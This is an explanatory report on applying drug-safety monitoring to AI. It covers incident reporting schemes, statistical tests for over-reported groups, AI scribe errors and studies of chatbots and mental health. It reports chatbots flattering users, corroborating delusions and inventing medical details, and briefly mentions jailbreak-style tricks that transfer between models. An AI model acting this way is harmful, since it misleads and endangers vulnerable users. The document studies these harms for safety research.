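Celecoxib was a good comparison because doctors prescribed it and rofecoxib for much the same complaints. Comparing rofecoxib users with people who took no painkillers could have confused the effects of the drug with those of arthritis. However, Kaiser's records did not reliably show who smoked or bought aspirin without a prescription, and either could have distorted the result.

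A placebo-controlled trial of 2,586 patients gave clearer evidence of harm. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 0.78 with placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

Researchers combined reports and records much faster to investigate myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after mRNA vaccination against COVID-19. In early 2021, reports from Israel and the United States described cases mainly in young men, often within days of the second dose. The illness is uncommon at that age, and the timing made the cases easy to connect with the vaccine. US researchers then used the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health systems, to compare people in the days after vaccination with similar people whose last dose was several weeks earlier. Because both groups had chosen vaccination, the comparison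 avoided many of the differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The researchers confirmed an excess of cases in the first week after vaccination.

### What regulators can do

A confirmed risk does not always end a drug's sale. In June 2021 the FDA added a warning about myocarditis to the information for the two mRNA vaccines, and both stayed in use because the agency judged that their benefits outweighed the risk. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre analyses reports for the World Health Organization's programme. Its *Communicating signals* explains that the centre alerts national regulators but leaves them to decide how to respond. They can warn the public, change the information for patients or remove the drug from the market.

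| Action | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Change the official product information | The FDA can order it if the company does not agree | The European Commission decides for drugs with EU-wide approval; national regulators decide for most others |
| Require a new safety study | The FDA | EMA or national regulators, depending on the approval |
| Restrict who may prescribe or receive the drug | The FDA, through a mandatory safety programme | The Commission or national regulators, as a condition of approval |
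| Suspend or withdraw approval | The FDA, after offering the company a hearing; the health secretary can suspend approval at once if the danger is imminent | The Commission or national regulators; a member state can suspend use on its territory in an emergency |

For drugs with EU-wide approval, EMA's safety committee assesses the evidence and recommends an action, but the European Commission makes the binding decision. Drugs approved nationally can also come under a joint European decision if several countries have the same concern.

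The FDA could not order a label change until the 2007 law gave it that power. It had to negotiate with Merck over the label for rofecoxib, which did not include the results of the 2000 trial until April 2002, after a delay of nearly two years.

Restrictions can make even a very dangerous drug usable. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and doctors now use it mainly against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests and use contraception, and only registered prescribers and pharmacies can supply the drug.

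Companies often withdraw a drug voluntarily, as Merck did. When they resist, removal can take years. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the FDA withdrew approval of the drug in April 2023.

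## Drug-safety methods applied to AI

Drug regulators have agreed on rules for what counts as a case and have established ways to find patterns among cases. AI has no equivalent, and according to Mengesha and colleagues, there is no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time. Several research groups have therefore tried to apply drug-safety methods to AI, starting with the algorithms that hospitals use.

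### What each proposal borrows

In 2021 Peter Embi, a physician who studies medical data systems, introduced the word "algorithmovigilance" in a commentary on a study of racial bias in software that predicts depression after childbirth. He used it to mean evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the harmful effects of algorithms in health care, a definition that closely follows the standard one for pharmacovigilance. The main idea he took from medicine is that monitoring must continue for as long as a product is in use. This applies even more to prediction software than to drugs. A drug's molecule stays the same, but an algorithm can become less accurate when a hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping change, even if nobody has modified the software.

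*Safe before sale*, a 2023 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposes giving regulators powers over large general-purpose AI models like those the FDA has over drugs and high-risk medical devices. Developers would have to show that a model is safe, and regulators would have access to the evidence and could keep demanding it after release. The FDA's approach is difficult to apply to chatbots because the agency approves a drug for a particular disease and weighs its benefits against its risks for those patients. A chatbot has no comparable list of uses, since people can use it to write code, plan holidays or seek comfort after a death.

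*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes adverse-event reporting for AI, in which a government body collects reports from companies, users and others. Such a scheme is cheaper than an approval system, which matters when regulators are short of money. The paper compares the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with a single $4 billion investment by Amazon in the AI company Anthropic. The designers of a reporting scheme must decide which events count, what a report contains, who must send it and by when, who may read it, and what penalties and protections apply.

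Gailmard and colleagues recommend that reporting at first be compulsory only for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for milder ones. This resembles the drug rule that companies must quickly report cases that are both serious and unexpected. The limit should keep the number of compulsory reports manageable, but harms that are slight in each person would be reported only voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues add that the reports might reveal risks that existing regulators have the power to address, so a reporting scheme need not wait for a new AI regulator.

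Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting schemes in nine US industries, including pharmaceuticals, aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. Their framework has seven dimensions: the scheme's goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far a danger must develop before it is reportable, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what the recipient does next. They argue that schemes for learning from mistakes and schemes for punishing them usually need opposite designs, because people are unlikely to volunteer a report that could lead to a fine.

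Aviation separates collecting safety reports from enforcing the rules. The US aviation regulator has NASA run its voluntary reporting scheme. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it can promise anonymity. Drug regulators face less conflict between the two roles because a doctor who reports a side effect is seldom responsible for it. In AI, the people who know most about a fault often work for the company that could be fined, so aviation may be the better model for voluntary reports from staff. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers still have no channel for users to report harm.

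Shayne Longpre and colleagues want to adapt cybersecurity's system of flaw disclosure to AI. A security researcher who finds a weakness usually tells the manufacturer privately and allows time to fix it before publishing the finding. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the group's most ambitious proposal, a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would keep a public record of known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. Ruth Appel, one of the researchers, explains that flaws often transfer between systems with similar training data or designs. A trick that makes one chatbot give dangerous instructions may therefore also work on a competitor's, and the centre could warn both companies.

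In Wei and Heim's terms, a flaw is a condition of the system that could contribute to an incident, whereas an incident is an event. Researchers can therefore report a flaw before anybody gets hurt, but a list of flaws does not show how often each one causes harm. For many software bugs, one good report is enough for a programmer to fix the problem, but some AI harms become recognisable only when many people report similar experiences.

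### Aggregated individual reporting

Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is the first author of three papers on how to combine such reports. The most general of them, by Dai and colleagues, proposes "aggregated individual reporting", which has three components:

1. **Individual reporting.** People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
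2. **Aggregation for evaluation.** Somebody combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
3. **Action that depends on the evaluation.** Certain results lead the organisation in charge to do something, such as investigate or withdraw an update.

These requirements exclude most existing schemes. The AI Incident Database covers every AI system, so its entries together do not describe a single product, and Clio starts from all conversations instead of complaints. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that meets all three requirements for an AI system.

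The closest model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), whose staff look for side effects that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine. Dai and colleagues contrast it with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a response. This may help the customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together. The complaints may have had more influence than this suggests, since the bureau has said they inform its supervision of banks. Still, patterns across complaints are easy to miss when each one is handled separately.

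The organisation that runs the scheme can be one of three kinds, and the choice affects what it can see and do.

| Administrator | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party: the provider | OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT | Knows when each update went out and can withdraw it | Can ignore the findings or keep them secret |
| Second-party: an organisation that uses the system | A hospital collects reports about software that writes its medical notes | Can change how staff use the system and complain to the supplier | Cannot repair the system itself |
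| Third-party: an outside body | A charity or government agency collects reports about a bank's lending algorithm | Can use publicity or legal action | Sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money |

Third parties have had some success. Volunteers used a browser extension from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to report recommended YouTube videos they regretted watching. The resulting 2021 study found that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. A similar project on ride-hailing drivers' pay contributed to new legislation. But many third-party projects depend on grants, and a browser extension that checked Uber drivers' pay no longer exists.

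People can also abuse open reporting. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which crowds flood a website with hostile reviews, and people could do the same to an AI company they dislike. A provider could limit the damage by accepting reports only from accounts that have used the system and asking reporters to include the conversation. An outside body usually cannot check the account or the conversation.

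### What doctors reported about AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, tried a second-party version of the method in a large US hospital system. They collected comments that doctors typed into a scribe from the company Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors. Only 55 of the doctors commented, and they left 467 comments in all, about one for every 107 appointments.

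A program grouped the comments by meaning, much as Clio groups conversations. The researchers discarded 77 comments in groups unrelated to safety, such as requests for new features, then grouped the remaining 390 again. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors, including wrong doses, misspelled drug names and missing details on how to reduce a dose gradually. Other doctors complained that the scribe had attributed statements to the wrong person or invented a condition the patient did not have.

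The second round of grouping mattered because the first had set aside 148 comments as noise, although some were relevant to safety. A hospital that relied on the first round alone could have overlooked almost a third of its reports.

The 72 comments amount to 1.4 for every 1,000 appointments, but this is not the scribe's rate of medication errors, because doctors may correct a wrong dose in the draft without telling anybody. Of the 470 doctors, 415 left no comments. If doctors reported one medication error in ten, the true rate would be about 14 per 1,000. The comments also don't show how many errors remained in the final notes or harmed a patient. Dai and colleagues present the results as signals that need further study.

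A single doctor who comments often can also make the software look worse in one specialty than in others. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. The scribe may be bad at sleep medicine, or other specialists may have met just as many errors and not reported them. The most active doctor wrote 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. Counting doctors as well as comments would reveal such imbalances.

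### A test for groups that report too often

Investigators can check whether a group sends more than its share of reports even if they don't know how often people report. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that raises an alarm when a group's share of reports exceeds *β* times its share of users. The people who run the scheme choose *β*.

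An excess of reports could mean more harm or a greater tendency to report. The two are related by

relative risk = (share of reports / share of users) / over-reporting.

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Over-reporting is the group's reports per harm, including mistaken reports, divided by the average for all users. If over-reporting is at most *b*, an alarm implies a relative risk of at least *β*/*b*. With *β* = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4.

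Suppose a system has 100,000 users, 20,000 of them in one group, and receives 1,000 reports, 350 of them from that group. The group makes up 20% of users and sends 35% of reports, a ratio of 1.75. If users send an average of one report for every two harms, there were 2,000 harms, a rate of 2%. If the group sends 25% more reports per harm than average (0.625 instead of 0.5), its 350 reports represent 560 harms, a rate of 2.8%, or 1.4 times the average. The difference from other users is larger because the average includes the group. The other 80,000 users suffered 1,440 harms, a rate of 1.8%, so the group's rate is about 1.56 times theirs.

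A regulator would want to check after every report instead of waiting for a fixed number. Repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test greatly increase the chance of a false alarm, because coincidence could trigger one at any check. Dai and colleagues tried three tests that allow for repeated checks. The test they consider the best compromise works like a series of bets against the assumption that the group's share of reports is no higher than *β* times its share of users.

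The test begins with an imaginary stake of 1. In the example above, where the limit is 35% of reports, a bet of size 0.5 means that each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.35) = 1.325, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.825. If the true share is 35%, the stake stays the same on average, so it is unlikely ever to become very large. If the true share is 50%, the stake tends to grow. The real test adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

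Testing more groups raises the stake needed to trigger the alarm. To keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of 29 groups at 10% or less, the stake must reach 29 / 0.1 = 290. At a true share of 50%, the bets in the example would reach that level after roughly 130 reports. With 290 groups, the stake would have to be ten times as large, but this would take only about 50 more reports because the stake grows by multiplication.

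### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues applied the tests to VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With *β* = 2, the three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports. The betting test needed 61 and would have flagged them on 23 March 2021, about three months before the FDA added its warning. It would have flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, but most of them became eligible for the vaccine only around then. With *β* = 3, the betting test still needed only 80 reports to flag the young men.

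This speed partly reflects hindsight, because the researchers knew to look at myocarditis. They point out, though, that case descriptions published in early 2021 could have suggested it. They chose *β* = 2 by assuming that no group's rate of mistaken reports was more than twice the average reporting rate, so an alarm implies only that some of the group's reports describe real myocarditis. Young men get myocarditis from other causes more often than most people do, so they could be over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine were harmless. Showing that the vaccine raised the risk required the later comparisons with health records.

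The mortgage experiment was harder, and its reports were simulated. Journalists had found racial disparities in US mortgage decisions in 2019. Dai and colleagues studied about 183,000 applicants at three large lenders and defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They then tested three patterns of complaint among refused applicants: those with healthier finances complained more often, everyone complained, or those with weaker finances complained more often.

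| *β* | Average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm | True relative risk of the first group flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 403–638 | 1.65–1.70 |
| 1.4 | 718–1,542 | 1.68–1.77 |
| 1.6 | 1,688–4,157 | 1.71–1.82 |
| 1.8 | 4,629–16,425 | 1.76–1.98 |

The ranges cover the three patterns. The test took longest when people with healthy finances complained most, even though their complaints were the most accurate. At *β* = 1.8, one of 100 runs under that pattern raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. These are large numbers for a new reporting scheme. At its rate of 467 comments in 16 months, the hospital in the scribe study would have needed decades to collect 16,425.

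### How well the test's assumptions hold

The guarantee depends on the limit on over-reporting, which nobody can check from the reports alone. In the mortgage experiment, the researchers could calculate the over-reporting because they had simulated the complaints. The worst group over-reported by a factor of 1.4, 2.3 or 2.7, depending on the pattern, so a limit of 1.25 would have been too low for at least one group in every pattern. With *β* = 1.75, the guaranteed relative risk is 1.4 if the limit of 1.25 holds, but only 0.65 if a group over-reports by a factor of 2.7. The test could then flag a group that suffers less harm than average.

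In practice the betting test did much better than this worst case, because the groups it flagged first had high rates of unfair refusal. The fastest of the three tests was less reliable. At *β* = 1.6, when people with weaker finances complained most, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. That figure may be a misprint, since the averages at the neighbouring values of *β* were 1.47 and 1.58, but even those are below the betting test's results.

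Dai and colleagues think it unlikely that the people with the least cause to complain would complain most. This is easier to imagine with chatbots, because the people most affected may like what the chatbot tells them and be the last to report it. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports harms at half the average rate would send exactly its expected share of reports, so the test would not raise an alarm however long it ran.

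The test also needs to know each group's share of users. A vaccination programme records age and sex, but the researchers still had to estimate the share of teenage boys, for example, by multiplying the share of teenagers by the share of males. A chatbot company may not reliably know its users' ages and almost never knows who has a history of psychosis. Reports may also not be statistically independent. The doctor who wrote 151 comments could have made any group they belonged to look badly affected, so a sensible version of the test would count each person once.

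The test detects only differences between groups, so it cannot detect a harm that affects everyone equally. The flattering version of GPT-4o appeared to affect users of all kinds, so complaints about it may not have come disproportionately from any age group or nationality.

A provider could avoid several of these problems by treating the users of a new version as the group. If it gives an update to a random 5% of users and they send more than 8.75% of the complaints, the ratio exceeds 1.75. The provider knows the group's share of users exactly, and random selection makes the two sets of users similar in their general willingness to complain. But the update can change that willingness. Users who enjoy being flattered will complain less, as OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update suggests.

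### AI systems already under surveillance

Some AI products already fall under medical safety monitoring because the law classes them as medical devices. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred, a kind of near miss that the state AI laws mostly leave out. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

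An analysis of reports on about 950 AI devices the FDA approved from 2010 to 2023 concluded that this reporting system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. One likely reason is that the rules suit equipment that visibly breaks. A nurse notices when an infusion pump stops, but software that reads chest scans could begin to miss slightly more tumours in one hospital without any single scan looking like a malfunction. The missed tumours may be discovered a year later or never.

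Counts of device reports are also hard to compare. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a page by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists 136 adverse events in the United States for software that plans radiation treatment and 137 for software that simulates blood flow in the heart. The radiation software had 45 recalls and the blood-flow software had none. Without the number of patients and the severity of each event, these counts do not show which software is safer.

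A hospital may not know that AI was involved in a safety event. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes an expert who says that in many settings there is "no consistent way to link a safety event back to a specific AI system". If a patient gets the wrong dose, the person filling in the incident form may blame the doctor who signed the note, even though an AI scribe wrote it. Adding a field to the form for the name and version of any AI system would be an easy improvement. It would help most with products such as scribes, because it is unclear whether medical-device rules apply to them, as Dai and colleagues note in the scribe study.

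Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began with drugs, now also accepts reports from patients and clinicians about medical devices, including software and AI that qualify as devices. Someone who got wrong advice to stay at home from a symptom-checking app could report it just as they would a drug reaction. As with drugs, people have to know that the scheme exists and suspect that the app was at fault.

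How mental health chatbots are monitored depends heavily on whether they legally count as medical devices. In November 2025 the FDA, which had not yet authorised any mental health devices based on generative AI, asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to assess them and what monitoring they would need after release. One hypothetical product was a prescription chatbot for treating depression. A prescription would restore much of what makes drug surveillance work, including a known patient, a diagnosis and a clinician who could report a bad outcome.

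Most people who discuss their distress with AI use a general chatbot that no doctor has prescribed. Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The FDA's policy on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, also leaves many low-risk products outside its device rules if they don't claim to treat a disease. Medical surveillance therefore misses most of the more than one million ChatGPT users a week who show signs of suicidal planning, though it could cover a small company that advertised a chatbot for depression.

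### How AI differs from a drug

The differences do not all make AI harder to monitor. Providers have some kinds of evidence that a drug regulator would envy.

| | Drugs | General-purpose AI | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Rarely change once on sale | Models, instructions and filters may change within weeks | Each version collects few reports |
| Uses | A list of approved uses and doses | Almost any task | Hard to find a fair comparison |
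| Who reports | Often a doctor or pharmacist | Usually the user or a relative, if anybody | Fewer reports and less medical detail |
| Causation | The drug acts on the body | Harm often depends on what the user believes and does next | Individual cases are harder to judge |
| Record of exposure | A prescription, which does not prove that the patient took the drug | A full transcript, if the provider kept it | Investigators can see exactly what the user read |
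| Denominator | Estimated from sales or prescriptions | The provider can count users and conversations | Rates are possible, but mainly for the provider |
| Repeating the exposure | May endanger the patient | The provider can rerun the prompt | Safe experiments on the system |

Frequent updates weaken safety signals, and better reporting can only partly fix this. Suppose a chatbot draws 60 reports of a certain harm in a year and its provider releases 12 versions, so each version gets five reports on average. A version that doubled the harm would get ten on average. But even if nothing changed all year, there is about a one in three chance that at least one version would get ten or more. Pooling the versions gives steadier numbers but hides short-lived faults. Vaccine makers have a milder form of this problem, which is why they record batch numbers. Reports about AI systems need version labels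 for the same reason, and only the provider can reliably supply them.

Rerunning a prompt resembles rechallenge with a drug, but has the advantage of exposing nobody to the danger. If a new version of an AI system recommends a harmful dose in 30 of 1,000 attempts and the old version does so in 3, the update almost certainly made the answer more common. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes a similar check for AI medical devices. Companies would periodically repeat tests on existing data to see whether the results are stable, and the tests would be combined with registries that pool results from many health systems.

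A rerun works only if the provider has kept the old model, its standing instructions and whatever the system remembered about the user. Like tests before release, it can also miss rare answers. A long relationship with a chatbot is harder to repeat because each of the user's messages depended on the chatbot's previous reply. The provider can replay the model's side of any single exchange, but it cannot rerun six months of conversations to see how a less agreeable chatbot would have affected the user's life.

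Even a perfect rerun shows only that the system tends to produce the answer, not that the answer caused the injury. Sometimes the cause of the injury is easy to establish. If a person takes the dose a chatbot recommended and is poisoned, a doctor can confirm the cause with a blood test. It is harder after a suicide or a psychotic episode, because investigators have to consider illness, relationships, drugs and sleep, and the transcript may show the person's despair but not its source. Recovery after a user stops using the chatbot is only weak evidence that the chatbot caused the harm, as is recovery after a patient stops taking a drug.

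### Which methods carry over

The rules for a valid drug report would transfer to AI with little change. A minimum AI report could require an identifiable person, an identifiable reporter, a named system and version, and a harmful event. Drug companies may not withhold a report because they doubt that the drug caused the harm. The same rule would be especially useful for AI, since AI companies have an obvious interest in blaming something else. Companies also would not have to prove causation in the cases where it is hardest to prove.

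Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. Drug regulators count every patient affected, while software engineers record a recurring bug once. An AI scheme needs to count everyone harmed, to judge how serious the problem is, and add a shared label for the fault, so that engineers do not investigate it repeatedly.

Disproportionality analysis works poorly for AI if it compares unlike products. Suppose emotional dependence accounts for 20% of reports about a companion chatbot and 1% of reports about a coding assistant. The proportional reporting ratio is 20, but this may only reflect how differently people use the two products. Comparing two companion chatbots, or two versions of one, would be much fairer. Even this requires a shared database and a common dictionary of harms, like drug regulators' MedDRA. AI has several competing lists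 of harms and no central collection of users' reports. Shrinkage, which tempers ratios based on a few reports, would work as well for chatbots as for drugs once such a database existed.

Under-reporting will probably be at least as bad as with drugs. The lack of a prescriber is unlikely to be the only reason, since nearly nine in ten doctors in the scribe study never commented, even with a comment box in front of them. Schools, clinics and employers that deploy chatbots could report on behalf of their users. When no such organisation is involved, the provider's logs are often the only record apart from the user's own.

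The FDA's Sentinel approach to querying medical records may suit AI usage logs better than a central database would. A regulator could send several AI companies the same definition of a harm and the same classifier, have each company run it on its own conversations, and receive only counts and error rates. Users' conversations would stay where they are, and the companies could no longer choose their own definitions. The regulator would still need an independent reviewer to read a sample of the flagged conversations at each company, because a classifier that is accurate on one chatbot's conversations may be much less accurate on another's.

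## Health records, surveys and trials

Usage logs do not show what happens to people after a chat. Researchers have studied chatbots and mental health by searching psychiatric notes, surveying the public and running trials, so the results of the three methods can be compared.

### Searching psychiatric notes

Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University led a study of 53,974 patients who had contact with one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. His group searched about 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders.

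These 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, which is coincidentally the same as OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures are not comparable, because the Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes suggested harm over almost three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users whose messages showed those possible signs in one week.

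The Danish figure is a minimum, not a rate, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search missed notes that mentioned only chatbots such as Gemini or Replika. If a tenth of the patients, about 5,400 people, had used a chatbot, the notes found would cover only 2% of them. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks the rise in such notes partly reflects greater awareness among staff, so it does not show how fast the problem is growing.

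Even the minimum covers only cases of possible harm, because some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. These counts do not show whether harm outweighs benefit, because a psychiatrist has more reason to record a delusion than a helpful chat.

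*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering December 2022 to the start of April 2026. It identified 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. A simple keyword count would have included all of them, but three raters classed 28 as having "AI psychosis", a popular term, not a diagnosis, for delusions that arise or worsen during chatbot use. Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes recorded no conversations with it.

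The raters also used four categories that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had proposed. Harvard's *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026) explains that these categories describe AI's role in a delusion as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. Amplifier was the most common rating, in 18 of the 28 cases. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. People in early psychosis may be especially vulnerable, but doctors may also ask new patients more about their recent lives.

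Most of the Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point out that this model was more sycophantic. The timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to the cases. About 23 of the 40 months they searched came after its release, so 57% of the cases would have fallen in that period if the monthly rate had been constant. Chatbot use was also growing.

### What individual cases add

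Case reports give much more detail than a search of thousands of records. UCSF (2026) describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". She had slept little for days, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking.

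Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the case, sees three possible links between chatbots and psychosis. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness, much as one of his patients takes many showers when becoming manic. It may cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may hasten or worsen an illness the person would have developed anyway.

In other published cases, it is just as hard to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her chat log went back three months, but when she reached hospital she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main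 cause. The logs in such cases can show what the chatbot wrote and when, but not how the patient would have fared without it.

Counts from individual clinicians are a poor guide to the general population. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises interviews by the *New York Times* with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in a year. Her count is more useful because it includes the total, but all of those people faced charges for violent felonies.

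### What surveys can and cannot count

Surveys reach people who never see a psychiatrist. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults whose demographics matched the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. The question was broad enough to include someone who once asked a chatbot for comfort after an argument. The respondents had signed up for a month of conversations with AI, so people who avoid it were probably under-represented.

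Survey estimates of chatbot use vary with the wording of the question and with who answers it. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that between 25% and 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, but some of the underlying surveys covered the general population in Germany and Britain, while others covered only chatbot users in the United States. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 teenagers in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support, whereas Kirk and colleagues cite reports that up to 70% of US teenagers use AI for companionship. Both figures can be true because a teenager can enjoy chatting with an invented character without seeking help for a mental health problem.

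Surveys and logs can give very different impressions of the same people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 ChatGPT users. About 80% said they had used AI for social purposes at some point, yet only 3.2% of the conversations collected from participants concerned relationships or personal reflection. Most of them had used AI socially, but they used it far more often for other things.

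None of these figures measures harm. Asking people directly whether a chatbot has harmed them would miss those who still believe what it told them. Researchers would do better to give people a standard symptom questionnaire at least twice and compare changes in their symptoms with their chatbot use. Follow-up questions can also show what people did after a chat. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

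Many studies find that people who use chatbots more, or more dependently, also have lower well-being. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports a correlation between problematic use and mental health symptoms. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. All three of Sarma's possibilities could produce such correlations.

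### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A trial can separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to different kinds of use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of interacting (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the person liked). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

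The differences between the groups were small. The table gives regression coefficients adjusted for each person's starting score and daily use. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Yes |
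| Personal topics, compared with any topic | +0.03 | −0.06 | Yes |
| More daily time with the chatbot | +0.03 | +0.10 | No |

The last row attracted concern because it links heavier use to more loneliness and dependence. Heavier users also spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so someone who was becoming lonelier during the month may have chatted more for that reason. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not remove this problem.

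Adjusting for daily use also weakens the randomised comparisons. People given the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal use therefore matches unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, who may differ in other ways. Comparing everyone in each group without this adjustment would have kept the full benefit of random assignment.

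On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but spent less time with other people. Because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. They did not measure dependence and problematic use until participants had been chatting for a week, so the starting scores already included any effect from that week.

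### Warmer chatbots, and two weeks without AI

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached to it. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal calculations, to create five versions of Meta's Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Each of the 2,028 adults from their survey talked to one version about either emotional topics or politics, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

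The warmer versions made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more interested in future AI companionship. The estimated difference in emotional health between the warmer and colder versions was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

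That small gap may not mean the emotional conversations did harm. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. The emotional-topic group did about as well as these people, while the politics group did better. The researchers did not randomly assign people to chat once or for a month, so this comparison is less reliable.

An average can also hide a minority who react badly. In the month-long trial, 23% of people grew to like the AI less but felt sadder at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. They identified it from weekly and daily ratings, not clinical diagnoses.

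Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when people stop using AI. They recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to avoid AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. This group also reported seeing more people in person. The researchers found no significant effect on mood, wider psychological well-being or working time.

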